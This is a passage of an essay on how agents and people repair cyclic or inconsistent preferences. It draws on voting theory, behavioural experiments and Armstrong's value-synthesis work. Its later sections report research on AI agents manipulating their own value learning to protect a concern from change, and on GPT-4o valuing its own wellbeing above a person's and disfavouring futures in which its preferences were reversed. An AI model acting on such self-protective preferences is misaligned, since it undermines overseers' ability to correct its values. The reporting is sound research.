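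In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the majority between the other two. With margins of 40, 30 and 10 points, the solution is

$$p(A) = \frac{30}{80}, \qquad p(B) = \frac{10}{80}, \qquad p(C) = \frac{40}{80}$$

C had the lowest Borda score, but the model now gives it half the time because A beats B so heavily. The model can therefore greatly strengthen a weak concern. Suppose people were evenly split between A and C, and 70 percent preferred B to C, so that the margins matched the restaurant-goer's own enjoyment. Then always giving A would be a solution. If half a percent of people switched to C in each of its two comparisons, A would beat B by 40 points, B would beat C by 39, and C would beat A by 1. Any solution would then give C half the time.

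But when one answer beats every other by a majority, Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning always gives that answer, provided nothing holds the model close to its original behaviour. They describe Nash learning as preserving minority preferences because, under their assumptions, a majority winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. In the Pell Grant example, however, 80 percent of users prefer the other answer, so Nash learning would never give the students who need the grants the answer they prefer, and RLHF at β = 1 would serve them better.

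Halpern and colleagues give a different argument for Nash learning. Among methods that see only anonymous comparisons, it comes close to minimizing the worst-case loss of average welfare, while RLHF's worst-case loss can be at least about twice as large. This is a strong worst-case result about average welfare, but Nash learning could still ignore a minority in ordinary cases.

Other recent proposals keep more of the disagreement. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) trains on the whole network of preferences and their strengths, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for answers in proportion to the sizes of the groups in the population. Halpern and colleagues also survey an approach that fits several reward models, each consistent, whose combined votes match the data. These models resemble the set of utility functions that represented someone with gaps in their preferences.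 *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a similar mixture to explain cycles in language models' own choices.

However, different mixtures can fit the same data. The earlier group had shares of 45, 20, 25 and 10 percent. Another group might have 35 percent who rank the answers ABC, 30 percent BCA, 25 percent CAB and 10 percent ACB. It would produce the same majorities of 70, 65 and 55 percent, but B would be the favourite of 30 percent instead of 20. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers can't identify the mixture in general, and that people need to rank at least three. In this case, asking each person to rank A, B and C would identify it.

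## What people change when shown their own inconsistent choices

Least squares and ranked pairs make an agent's preferences consistent without any input from the agent about which ones it would rather keep. Experimenters have tested which preferences people keep, some by pointing out that their choices conflict and others by trading with them until they changed something.

### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

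Psychologists have often used two bets that pay almost the same on average. The likely bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their average payoffs are $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the likely bet when they can have only one, but put a higher price on the long shot when they value each bet separately. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

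In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found in three experiments that people often chose a bet they were likely to win over a long shot with a larger prize, yet put a higher price on the long shot. Of 173 people in the first experiment, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the likely bet. This seems to happen because people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it too little, whereas the chance of winning matters more to them in a direct choice. They later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

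Someone who prefers the likely bet but values it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5 is open to a money pump. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the likely bet, and buy that back for $3.50. The person ends up with no bet and $1.50 less. To prevent this, they could choose the long shot instead, value the long shot less, or value the likely bet more. But the likely bet never pays more than $4, so they can't sensibly value it at $5. Most of the change has to come from their choice or from the price they put on the long shot.

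Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, ran trades of this kind on their participants. The trades reduced the dollar size of the reversals more than their number. This makes sense if people were responding to their losses, because someone who narrows the gap between the two prices from $1.50 to 10 cents avoids nearly all of the loss while remaining inconsistent. By the same logic, an inconsistency that comes from a concern the agent gives very little weight may never cost enough to be worth fixing.

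Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, got a stronger result with a simpler task: a few losing rounds stopped most reversals. In *Rationality Spillovers* (2003), Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that participants mostly kept choosing the likely bet and lowered their price for the long shot. Reversals also became less common in a separate set of hypothetical choices, where nobody was exploiting the participants.

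People's prices can also move towards their choices when no one is exploiting the inconsistency. Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people bid for bets in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds most bids agreed with the bidders' choices.

If people change their prices to match their choices, the chance of winning ends up counting for more and the size of the prize for less. That doesn't show that they care more about the chance, because they may have been unsure how to turn a bet into a price. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, Kim and Hoffman (2015) removed the reversals by letting people watch the lotteries being played before they decided anything. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed earlier experiments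 and found that, when the incentives rewarded honest answers, a model of stable preferences with random errors fitted the data as well as any model could. If that is right, many of these people had a consistent ranking but made errors in reporting it, so they had no conflict between preferences to resolve.

### Savage changes his mind

The statistician Leonard Savage, who made independence one of the foundations of his theory of choice, violated it himself when the economist Maurice Allais questioned him in 1952. Savage later discussed the problem using a lottery with 100 tickets:

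| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred A to B and D to C. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so by independence they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

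Savage could have satisfied the axiom by switching from A to B or from D to C. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he kept A and switched from D to C, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He learned from the axiom that the two choices had to match, but he used his own taste to decide which one to change. Someone bolder could have reasoned in the same way and switched from A to B.

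In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden compare this episode with Broome's account of reasoning and with some behavioural economists' claim that people who violate the axioms have consistent preferences underneath. Savage formed his new preference for C over D by asking himself a new question, which he might have answered the other way. The preference didn't simply follow from the axiom and his preference for A.

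Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. In 1974 they gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money. Each person then read an argument against their choice and chose again. People who had violated the axiom read Savage's argument, and those who had satisfied it read Allais's. Allais's argument was roughly that it makes sense to hold on to a guaranteed fortune, but when both options are risky you may as well try for the bigger prize. More than half the group still chose Allais's way at the end.

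A 2024 repeat of the experiment involved 147 people and real money. Of the 60 people who first violated the axiom, 32 complied after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who first complied, 33 violated it after reading Allais's. The overall rate of violations stayed at about two in five, although only 28 people violated the axiom both times.

The kind of violation changed. At first, people who violated the axiom were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the opposite one, B with C. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. Nobody had offered an argument for the opposite pattern, and most people who had shown it gave it up. The wish for certainty, which an argument did support, influenced more choices than before. People may therefore be more likely to hold on to a concern after seeing their inconsistency if they can state it as a reason.

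### Dropping the rule or changing the choice

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Unlike Savage's readers, the participants had no expert telling them what to think. The researchers explained each rule with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Anyone who adopted a rule agreed to let it choose for them in a case that might determine their pay. About 85 percent adopted each of six standard axioms, including transitivity and independence, while about 10 percent adopted the opposite rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A".

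The participants then chose between real lotteries. Those who had adopted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had adopted, and let them change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or change nothing. The table gives percentages of these conflicts. The small remainder in each row covers cases where people did both, or changed their choices but stayed inconsistent.

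| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| The six opposite rules | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 |

Under the rule about irrelevant alternatives, a lottery you pick out of three should still be your pick when one of the other two is removed. Dominance requires taking the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize. Ninety percent of participants adopted dominance, more than any other rule, but they left half their violations of it in place. That looks more like confusion or tiredness than a considered rejection of the rule. In a version where choosing without a rule cost a dollar, people left 33 percent of conflicts unrevised at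 their first opportunity and 65 percent at their last.

People changed their choices to fit the axiom far more often than they gave up the axiom. But reversing any one preference in a cycle of three restores transitivity, and Nielsen and Rehbeck don't report which ones people reversed. They chose lotteries that would produce as many violations as possible, and say the experiment wasn't designed to show whether people became more or less cautious. In an online version about independence, anyone who wanted to follow the axiom had to pick from a list of choices that all satisfied it.

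One online participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and ended up changing all of them. If that is typical, people give up the preferences they were least sure about, much as ranked pairs drops the weakest comparison in a cycle. A concern that decides only near-ties would then tend to be overridden, because people are probably least sure about close choices. One comment is weak evidence, but a researcher could easily test this by asking people how confident they are in each choice before showing them the conflict.

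Results from the online version, which had 500 participants, are also a reason to be careful about treating revised choices as people's real preferences. When their choices conflicted with independence, people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed the choices in 36 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 percent. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 30 percent. People who followed the rule also responded faster, after 28 seconds instead of 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck think this might show a stronger preference for the rule, but some people may just have been glad to let it settle a hard question.

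### How well the corrections replicate

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data so that people with many violations didn't count for more than people with few. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms. But people corrected violations of an axiom significantly more often than violations of its opposite in only two of the six cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

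They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants who had adopted the rule and broken it corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. The difference was significant, but both figures were lower than the 71 and 17 percent calculated the same way from the original laboratory data. The online participants may have paid less attention, and 51 percent adopted the opposite rule, which suggests that many didn't understand it.

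Bayle and colleagues also changed most of the lotteries, partly because the original experiment had compared a single choice between two lotteries with several choices among three. A participant could have removed the conflict by changing either the single choice or the several others, so it was hard to tell what they had regarded as the mistake. Bayle and colleagues also point out that in two of the three transitivity tests, one lottery was clearly better than the rest, so a violation was probably a slip, and people correct slips readily. The high correction rate for transitivity may therefore be a poor guide to what people do when their cycle comes from concerns that really conflict.

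The experiments disagree most about independence. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes teaching people an axiom in the abstract before they choose from confronting them with an argument about choices they have already made. Bayle and colleagues think the results differ less than they seem to, because even in Nielsen and Rehbeck's data people corrected violations of independence no more reliably than violations of its opposite.

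People also become more consistent when nobody points out their inconsistencies. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025), 308 people in Britain and Germany saw the same 15 menus of lotteries five times without feedback. Significantly more of them chose consistently the last time than the first. Some of the improvement in other experiments may therefore come from having a second try.

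Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, studied larger but hypothetical decisions. They asked 596 Cornell students how they would invest for retirement, showed them where their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider. On average, the new answers fitted almost all the axioms better. The exception involved a counterfactual reference point, meaning an outcome that might have happened but didn't. The students may have cared about what might have happened, which the standard description of their options left out. Broome's Maurice had a similar concern, since he minded staying at home only if he had turned down a mountaineering trip.

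### A cycle built from near-ties

None of these experiments was designed to track what happens to a weak concern when someone repairs inconsistent preferences. The closest match to the coffee drinker, whose preference for less sugar mattered only between cups that tasted the same, is an older experiment in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). It used five gambles in which the prize fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. Tversky showed the prizes as numbers but the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so the chances in neighbouring gambles looked alike.

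Tversky picked eight students whose answers in a trial session suggested that they might be inconsistent. Most of them tended to choose the bigger prize when two gambles had similar chances of winning, and the better chance when the chances were far apart. Four of the five preferences in the full cycle favoured the bigger prize. Reversing the fifth would have ranked all the gambles by prize, even those with very different chances of winning.

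When interviewed afterwards, none of the students said they had noticed the cycle, and some didn't believe it until they saw the record. Tversky didn't ask them to repair it, so we can't tell whether they would have kept their choices in the four small comparisons or in the large one. They also may not have had cyclic preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that most data of this kind could come from people whose preferences are transitive at any moment but change over time.

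### Consistent prices with an arbitrary starting point

People can be consistent with a number that should never have mattered. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that much for each product, and then gave the most they would pay. These are the average answers for three products from the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest:

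| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Nearly everyone valued the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their digits. But students with low digits would pay about $7 more for it on average, and those with high digits about $29 more. The weight of a concern relative to money can evidently change a great deal while every ranking of the goods stays the same, and a test of whether those rankings are consistent wouldn't detect the change.

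In another of their experiments, students said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a payment of 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. Amounts the researchers suggested later had much less effect than the first one, so the order in which people saw the amounts mattered, as it did for the eater who compared pizzas one at a time.

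Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating these results. Bergman and colleagues (2010) found a clear effect of arbitrary numbers on prices among Swedish students, although it was smaller for those who did better on cognitive tests. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only a very weak effect for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate effect. Arbitrary numbers probably do shift prices in some settings, but usually by less than they did for the keyboard.

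## An agent that judges its own repairs

When Savage found that two of his choices conflicted, he kept the one he was surer of and changed the other. An agent without a firm view about either choice has to judge each possible repair by the same preferences that need repairing.

### An apple worth one dollar and two

Katja Grace imagines an agent that is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars, however many apples and dollars it has. Economists represent such preferences with indifference curves, which join combinations of goods that the agent values equally. A consistent agent's curves never cross, but this agent has two sets of curves that cross each other. By switching between them, it can get from any combination to any other through trades it is indifferent to.

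Suppose it has four apples. It sells three for a dollar each and buys one back for two dollars, so it has two apples and a dollar. It then sells an apple for a dollar and buys it back for two, which leaves two apples and no money. It could also recover the loss. If it sells one apple for two dollars, buys two for a dollar each, and then does the same again, it has four apples once more. Written as changes in apples and dollars, its two kinds of sale are (−1, 1) and (−1, 2), and

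$$(-1,2)-(-1,1)=(0,1), \qquad 2(-1,1)-(-1,2)=(-1,0)$$

One series of trades that the agent finds acceptable gains it a dollar for nothing, and another loses it an apple for nothing. It can make either series of trades in reverse. If it also thinks a loaf of bread is worth two dollars, it can gain or lose a loaf for nothing in the same way.

Grace infers that the agent implicitly values everything equally, which makes it hard to say why a money pump should bother it. The pizza eater lost a penny but also made three swaps and liked every one of them. Grace asks why the eater should reform because of the loss and ignore the gains. An agent whose trades make everything equal can call it an improvement to become either more or less coherent.

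### Whether one fault spreads everywhere

Grace's inference relies on transitivity. The agent is indifferent to each trade between four apples and two, but this makes four apples worth the same as two only if indifference carries over from one trade to the next. For this agent it doesn't, since it presumably still prefers two dollars to one when offered the choice. If the agent rejects transitivity, it needn't accept Grace's conclusion. If it accepts transitivity, it knows that its two prices for an apple are inconsistent, and it should drop one before drawing conclusions from them. Grace compares the problem to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction, but people who find a contradiction in their beliefs look for the false belief instead of concluding that everything is true.

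*A confusion about preference orderings* points out that a chain of trades also assumes the agent's past trades don't influence what it now prefers. An agent that followed Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it had turned down would stop selling before it lost two apples for nothing.

The fault may also stay local if it never affects choices involving money. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* argues that there may be no payment small enough to exploit a very weak preference. Someone exploiting the preference could ask for a tiny chance of a dollar, but producing that chance takes a physical device, and no device can produce arbitrarily small chances. Someone whose preferences among three pizzas are that weak might keep swapping slices without losing anything. Chains of swaps would make the pizzas equal to each other, but not to a holiday or a house. Grace,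 too, suspects that some incoherence stays within a limited region. The apple seller's incoherence can't stay limited because it involves dollars, which buy everything else the seller wants.

When money is involved, the loss does differ from the gains. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty says the usual complaint is that the victim ends up poorer and "better off in no respect". The pizza eater ended up with the original slice and a penny less, so only the loss lasted. Someone who cares about where they end up can object to that without deciding how the pizzas compare. This answers Grace's question well, but it counts against the three preferences as a set, and any repair would save the penny. Such losses may well push agents to pursue goals more consistently, as Grace argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), without determining which goals they pursue.

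### A cycle among the repairs

Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is considering three repairs, each of which reverses one of these preferences. After the repair it will choose once from all three options, so it can expect to get its new favourite. It can therefore judge each repair by how much it currently likes the option that would become its favourite.

| Repair | Preference it reverses | New ranking | Repair the old preferences put above it |
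|---|---|---|---|
| A-repair | C over A | A, B, C | C-repair |
| B-repair | A over B | B, C, A | A-repair |
| C-repair | B over C | C, A, B | B-repair |

The agent's preferences over the repairs form the same cycle as its preferences over the options. An exploiter could charge the agent a fee to switch from the A-repair to the C-repair, then to the B-repair, and then back to the A-repair. The agent would pay three fees and still have inconsistent preferences.

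The agent has more basis for choosing a repair if it expects to choose between two options at a time, because each repair then goes against its old preferences in only one kind of choice. If half its choices will be between A and B, 40 percent between B and C, and 10 percent between A and C, the A-repair overrules its old preferences 10 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the B-repair and 40 percent for the C-repair. Picking the repair that overrules them least often is a sensible way to stay close to its former self, but it gives little weight to a concern that seldom comes up. If a friend's comfort is the only reason for preferring C to A, the A-repair removes that preference no matter how much the comfort matters to the friend.

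Voting theorists have studied a similar problem, in which a society uses its voting rule to decide whether to keep that rule. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) assumes that voters judge rules by the results they produce. In one example, three voters rank four options x, y, z, w, and two voters rank them y, z, w, x. Plurality voting picks x, which has the most first places. The Borda count, which gives four points for a first place, three for a second and so on, picks y by 17 points to 14. Three of the five voters prefer x to y, so if the group uses the Borda count to choose between the two rules, it replaces the Borda count with plurality. In another example, a plurality vote replaces plurality with the Borda count.

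In *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* (2000), the economist Semih Koray studied voting rules that treat all options alike and always pick an option if everyone ranks it first. Koray proved that only dictatorships, in which the same voter always gets their way, select themselves whatever the voters want and whatever other rules are on the ballot. The 2025 paper shows that this remains true even if the rule faces just one rival at a time.

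If we treat an agent's concerns as voters, the only method guaranteed to select itself is one that lets a single concern decide everything. An agent's approval of its own method is therefore poor evidence that the method treated its weak concerns well. However, the theorem covers every possible set of voters, and many agents face an easier problem. Majority rule also selects itself when one option beats each of the others by a majority, but no option does this when the majority preferences form a cycle.

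### Thrift and the wish to be consistent

A preference from outside the cycle might settle which repair to make. An agent that dislikes waste has a reason to make some repair, but if A, B and C cost the same, it has no reason to make any particular one. If C is ten cents cheaper, the agent has a reason to choose the C-repair. A ten-cent saving would then determine how the agent ranks things it may care about far more.

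In an essay on why people who don't believe in moral truths should do ethics, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers someone who prefers a utopia to a vast population of barely happy lizards. This person would like the utopia even better if everyone in it were happier and it had some extra lives worth living. But they prefer the lizards to this expanded utopia, because the lizards have more total welfare and share it more equally. Carlsmith argues that any repair to these preferences gives up something the person cares about, and he asks why the money they would save should be worth it.

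Some people value consistency for its own sake. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, as saying that he cares about resolving inconsistencies. Carlsmith replies that this makes consistency one value among many, so we still have to ask how much of the others to give up for it. He makes an exception for outright contradictions, since nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, whatever they value. Cyclic preferences don't fall under this exception because it is possible to have them.

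Carlsmith also shows how a cycle can lead to a contradiction. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples. One lottery gives an equal chance of apples or pears, and a second gives an equal chance of oranges or grapes. If we pair apples with oranges and pears with grapes, the first lottery has the better prize in each pair. If we pair grapes with apples and oranges with pears, the second does. Anyone who ranks lotteries by pairing prizes in this way must therefore prefer each lottery to the other. This is a stronger objection to the cycle than the loss of a penny, because it doesn't require an exploiter. But the person could respond by no longer pairing prizes, and if they do repair the cycle, any repair will remove the contradiction.

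### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what to care about, such as wishing that price mattered less to them or that their friends mattered more. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives these wishes a formal role in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. Every value has a weight, and values can endorse or reject each other. His procedure goes through the values in some order and adjusts each one's weight by the endorsements and rejections of earlier values, multiplied by those values' weights. If an adjusted weight is negative, the procedure replaces it with zero. It then averages the results over all possible orders.

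Suppose a person gives a friend's comfort a weight of 0.1, and their wish to be a better friend, which has a weight of 0.3, fully endorses that concern. The friend's comfort gets 0.4 when the wish comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, for an average of 0.25, more than double the original weight. If the person instead has an equally strong wish not to be sentimental, which fully rejects the concern, the two results are 0 and 0.1, for an average of 0.05, half the original weight.

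Armstrong's later proposal in *A theory of human values* (2019) lets some preferences fall to zero if the person's other preferences reject them. It gives more protection to preferences about what kind of person to be. It combines these using a smooth version of the minimum instead of a sum, so the preference doing worst counts most. As a rough illustration, suppose someone has ten hours to divide between work and a friend. Each hour of work adds three points to their wish to be successful, and each hour with the friend adds one point to their wish to be a good friend. Maximising the total gives all ten hours to work, while maximising the lower of the two scores gives seven and a half hours to the friend. A weak concern can therefore get none of the hours or most of them, depending on whether the procedure classes it as part of the person's identity.

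A preference for simplicity can instead lead an agent to discard a minor concern. Armstrong mentions people who would rather follow total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, than a mixture of 99.99 percent total utilitarianism and 0.01 percent something else. They see the small concern as a flaw, and removing it loses almost nothing by their other standards.

Preferences about preferences can also conflict. Someone might rather be guided by taste than by price, by price than by health, and by health than by taste, and would then need another way to resolve the conflict. These preferences may also be bad. Wei Dai, commenting on *A theory of human values*, objects that many people have terrible preferences about what to value. Armstrong replies that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may lead to better results, but the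 designer decides which preferences are terrible, so the person is no longer judging the repair by their own standards.

### Defaults and chance

An agent's design can determine how it resolves an inconsistency when its preferences don't. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, Armstrong explains that his method has default procedures so that it always reaches an answer, and that strong preferences about preferences can override them. A default can be a general rule that doesn't name any option. For example, a reader of niplav's draft suggested counting the removal of a preference as one and a half times as bad as the addition of one. This rule doesn't help with a cycle of three, because each repair removes one preference and adds its reverse, so they all have the same penalty of 2.5.

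Armstrong admits that his defaults are somewhat arbitrary. His defence, in *Very different, very adequate outcomes* (2019), is that many different answers are good enough. Let $U_p$ measure how well someone's preferences are satisfied and $U_h$ how much pleasure they have, and combine them as

$$U = q\,U_p + (1-q)\,U_h$$

Armstrong thinks any q from 0.05 to 0.95 would give an acceptable future, though the futures would differ enormously. With q near 0, the person would be happy but have no say in anything, while with q near 1, they might get everything they chose and be miserable. A critic replies that if $U_p$ is the correct measure and lowering q from 1 to 0.05 halves it, the change is as bad as a 50 percent risk of losing everything. Armstrong answers that no value of q is the true one.

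If he is right, a default only has to leave every concern some influence. That seems a reasonable aim, but a positive weight doesn't guarantee much influence, as the person choosing a career found when enjoyment's weight was 0.0001. Armstrong concedes that even a weight of a few percent may not mean much, and that a smooth minimum might work better.

The agent could also draw lots, giving each of the three repairs an equal chance. Compared with the A-repair, the draw is as likely to give the agent something it prefers (C) as something it likes less (B). The same is true for the other two repairs, so the old preferences don't clearly favour any of them over the draw. However, if the draw picks the A-repair, the agent will wish it had got the C-repair and want to draw again. It has to go through with the result anyway, like the self-torturer who sticks to a plan.

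Drawing lots protects weak concerns fairly well. It gives them the same odds as settling the three comparisons one at a time in a random order, so at least one of the two preferences that come from the coffee drinker's wish for less sugar would always survive. If a concern supplied only one preference, that preference would survive two times in three. Carlsmith thinks a coin flip is less arbitrary than simply picking a repair, but says some part of the agent still loses out in expectation.

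An agent may dislike the process of repair enough to avoid it. David gained so little from the contract with John that a slight distaste for haggling would make him refuse it. Other people mind being told what they want. Armstrong notes in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* that many would reject on principle any account of their values that an AI produced. He suggests that if someone objects equally to every account, we may as well ignore the objection. That makes sense if the person must accept one of the accounts, but they might prefer to stay inconsistent.

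### Repairs that endorse themselves

The agent will probably be glad of whichever repair it makes. After the A-repair it ranks A first, so it thinks the A-repair was the best of the three. Had it made the B-repair or the C-repair instead, it would have thought that one was the best. The agent therefore can't choose a repair by asking which one it would approve of afterwards.

A person is in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium when their preferences agree with their views about those preferences. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong warns that this state is easy to reach by having very simple preferences or being indifferent to everything. He thinks the risk of losing valuable preferences is much greater than any gain in elegance. He adds that if many different minds ended up with the same simple preferences, that would suggest the process was discarding most of what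 they started with.

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point about AI. They argue that an AI reflecting on its goals will use its current preferences to choose its later ones. An AI that makes bad predictions has a reason to improve them, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will approve of that goal, because it will see that having the goal leads to more giant cheesecakes. They expect an AI to keep an impulse such as curiosity only if it values the impulse for its own sake. Otherwise, it may replace curiosity by explicitly calculating what is worth finding out.

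This is convincing for an agent whose current preferences agree about what to change. But an agent with cyclic preferences prefers each repair to one of the others, so something other than those preferences has to determine the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect small early differences to lead to very different results. They compare this to people who trace their whole outlook to a thought they had one day at age five, six or seven, and doubt they would have ended up the same without it.

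*Is strong coherence anti-natural?* argues that the coherent parts of a mind can win out over the rest, because they pursue their aims more efficiently than the other parts can obstruct them. When the restaurant-goer's preferences about their own enjoyment were circular, their concern for the friend's comfort was still consistent, so by this argument it could come to dominate. But consistency may not help a concern much if that concern rarely controls what the agent does.

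An agent that knows its preferences will change may also try to influence how they change. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that an agent that acts on its current values while still learning can have a motive to manipulate the learning. If one concern controls the agent's actions early on, the agent could use that time to protect that concern from later change.

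People's undecided values are easy to influence too. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. They come to oppose it if they first hear of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but favour it if they first hear of it as a way for efficient people to save effort. He proposes that an AI consult only futures in which the person decides without undue influence from the AI, but acknowledges that nobody has yet defined which futures those are.

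## Language models with consistent preferences and many aims

A language model will answer thousands of questions about which of two outcomes it prefers, so researchers can measure how consistent its choices are and compare weaker models with stronger ones. A preference in these studies is only a tendency to choose one option over another. The results bear on whether a model loses its weaker concerns as it becomes more consistent, and whether a consistent model has to be single-minded.

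### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Because a model's answers can vary, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually asked for a choice ten times in each order.

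They then fitted a utility function that treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with its own mean and variance. For outcomes x and y, let d be the mean for x minus the mean for y, and let s² be the sum of the two variances. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The more cyclic a model's choices are, the worse any utility function fits them.

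Mazeika and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models with higher scores chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent for a model that chose at random between the two outcomes in each pair. Higher-scoring models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

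The researchers compared different models. They didn't show a model its own cycles and let it repair them, as experimenters have done with people. The trend could come from better training data or a better grasp of the questions, without any pressure on a model to remove its inconsistencies.

### What the utilities contained

To see how models trade one good against another, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good. They found that a logarithmic curve often fitted the utility of N units of a good X very closely:

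$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan by comparing such curves. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models had utilities more similar to each other's, and they gave lower ratings to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences.

Few developers would have chosen these exchange rates, but they are compatible with consistent preferences. Training can also change what a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73 to 91 percent on questions not used in training.

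### Order, forced choice and wording

When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money when the amount was raised to $10,000, and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always answering "A" indicates indifference. They count such answers as a tie, which makes the fitted utilities more accurate.

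This explanation is plausible, but GPT-4o might instead have a gap between the car and a range of sums. A small improvement could distinguish these explanations, since a model with a gap might keep answering "A" at $3,500. Averaging over the two orders records a tie in both cases, and can also hide a habit of picking one position. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a Claude Opus model that showed almost no preference on eight questions of taste, such as choosing a name for a café. The average couldn't show whether the model was indifferent or stuck on one position.

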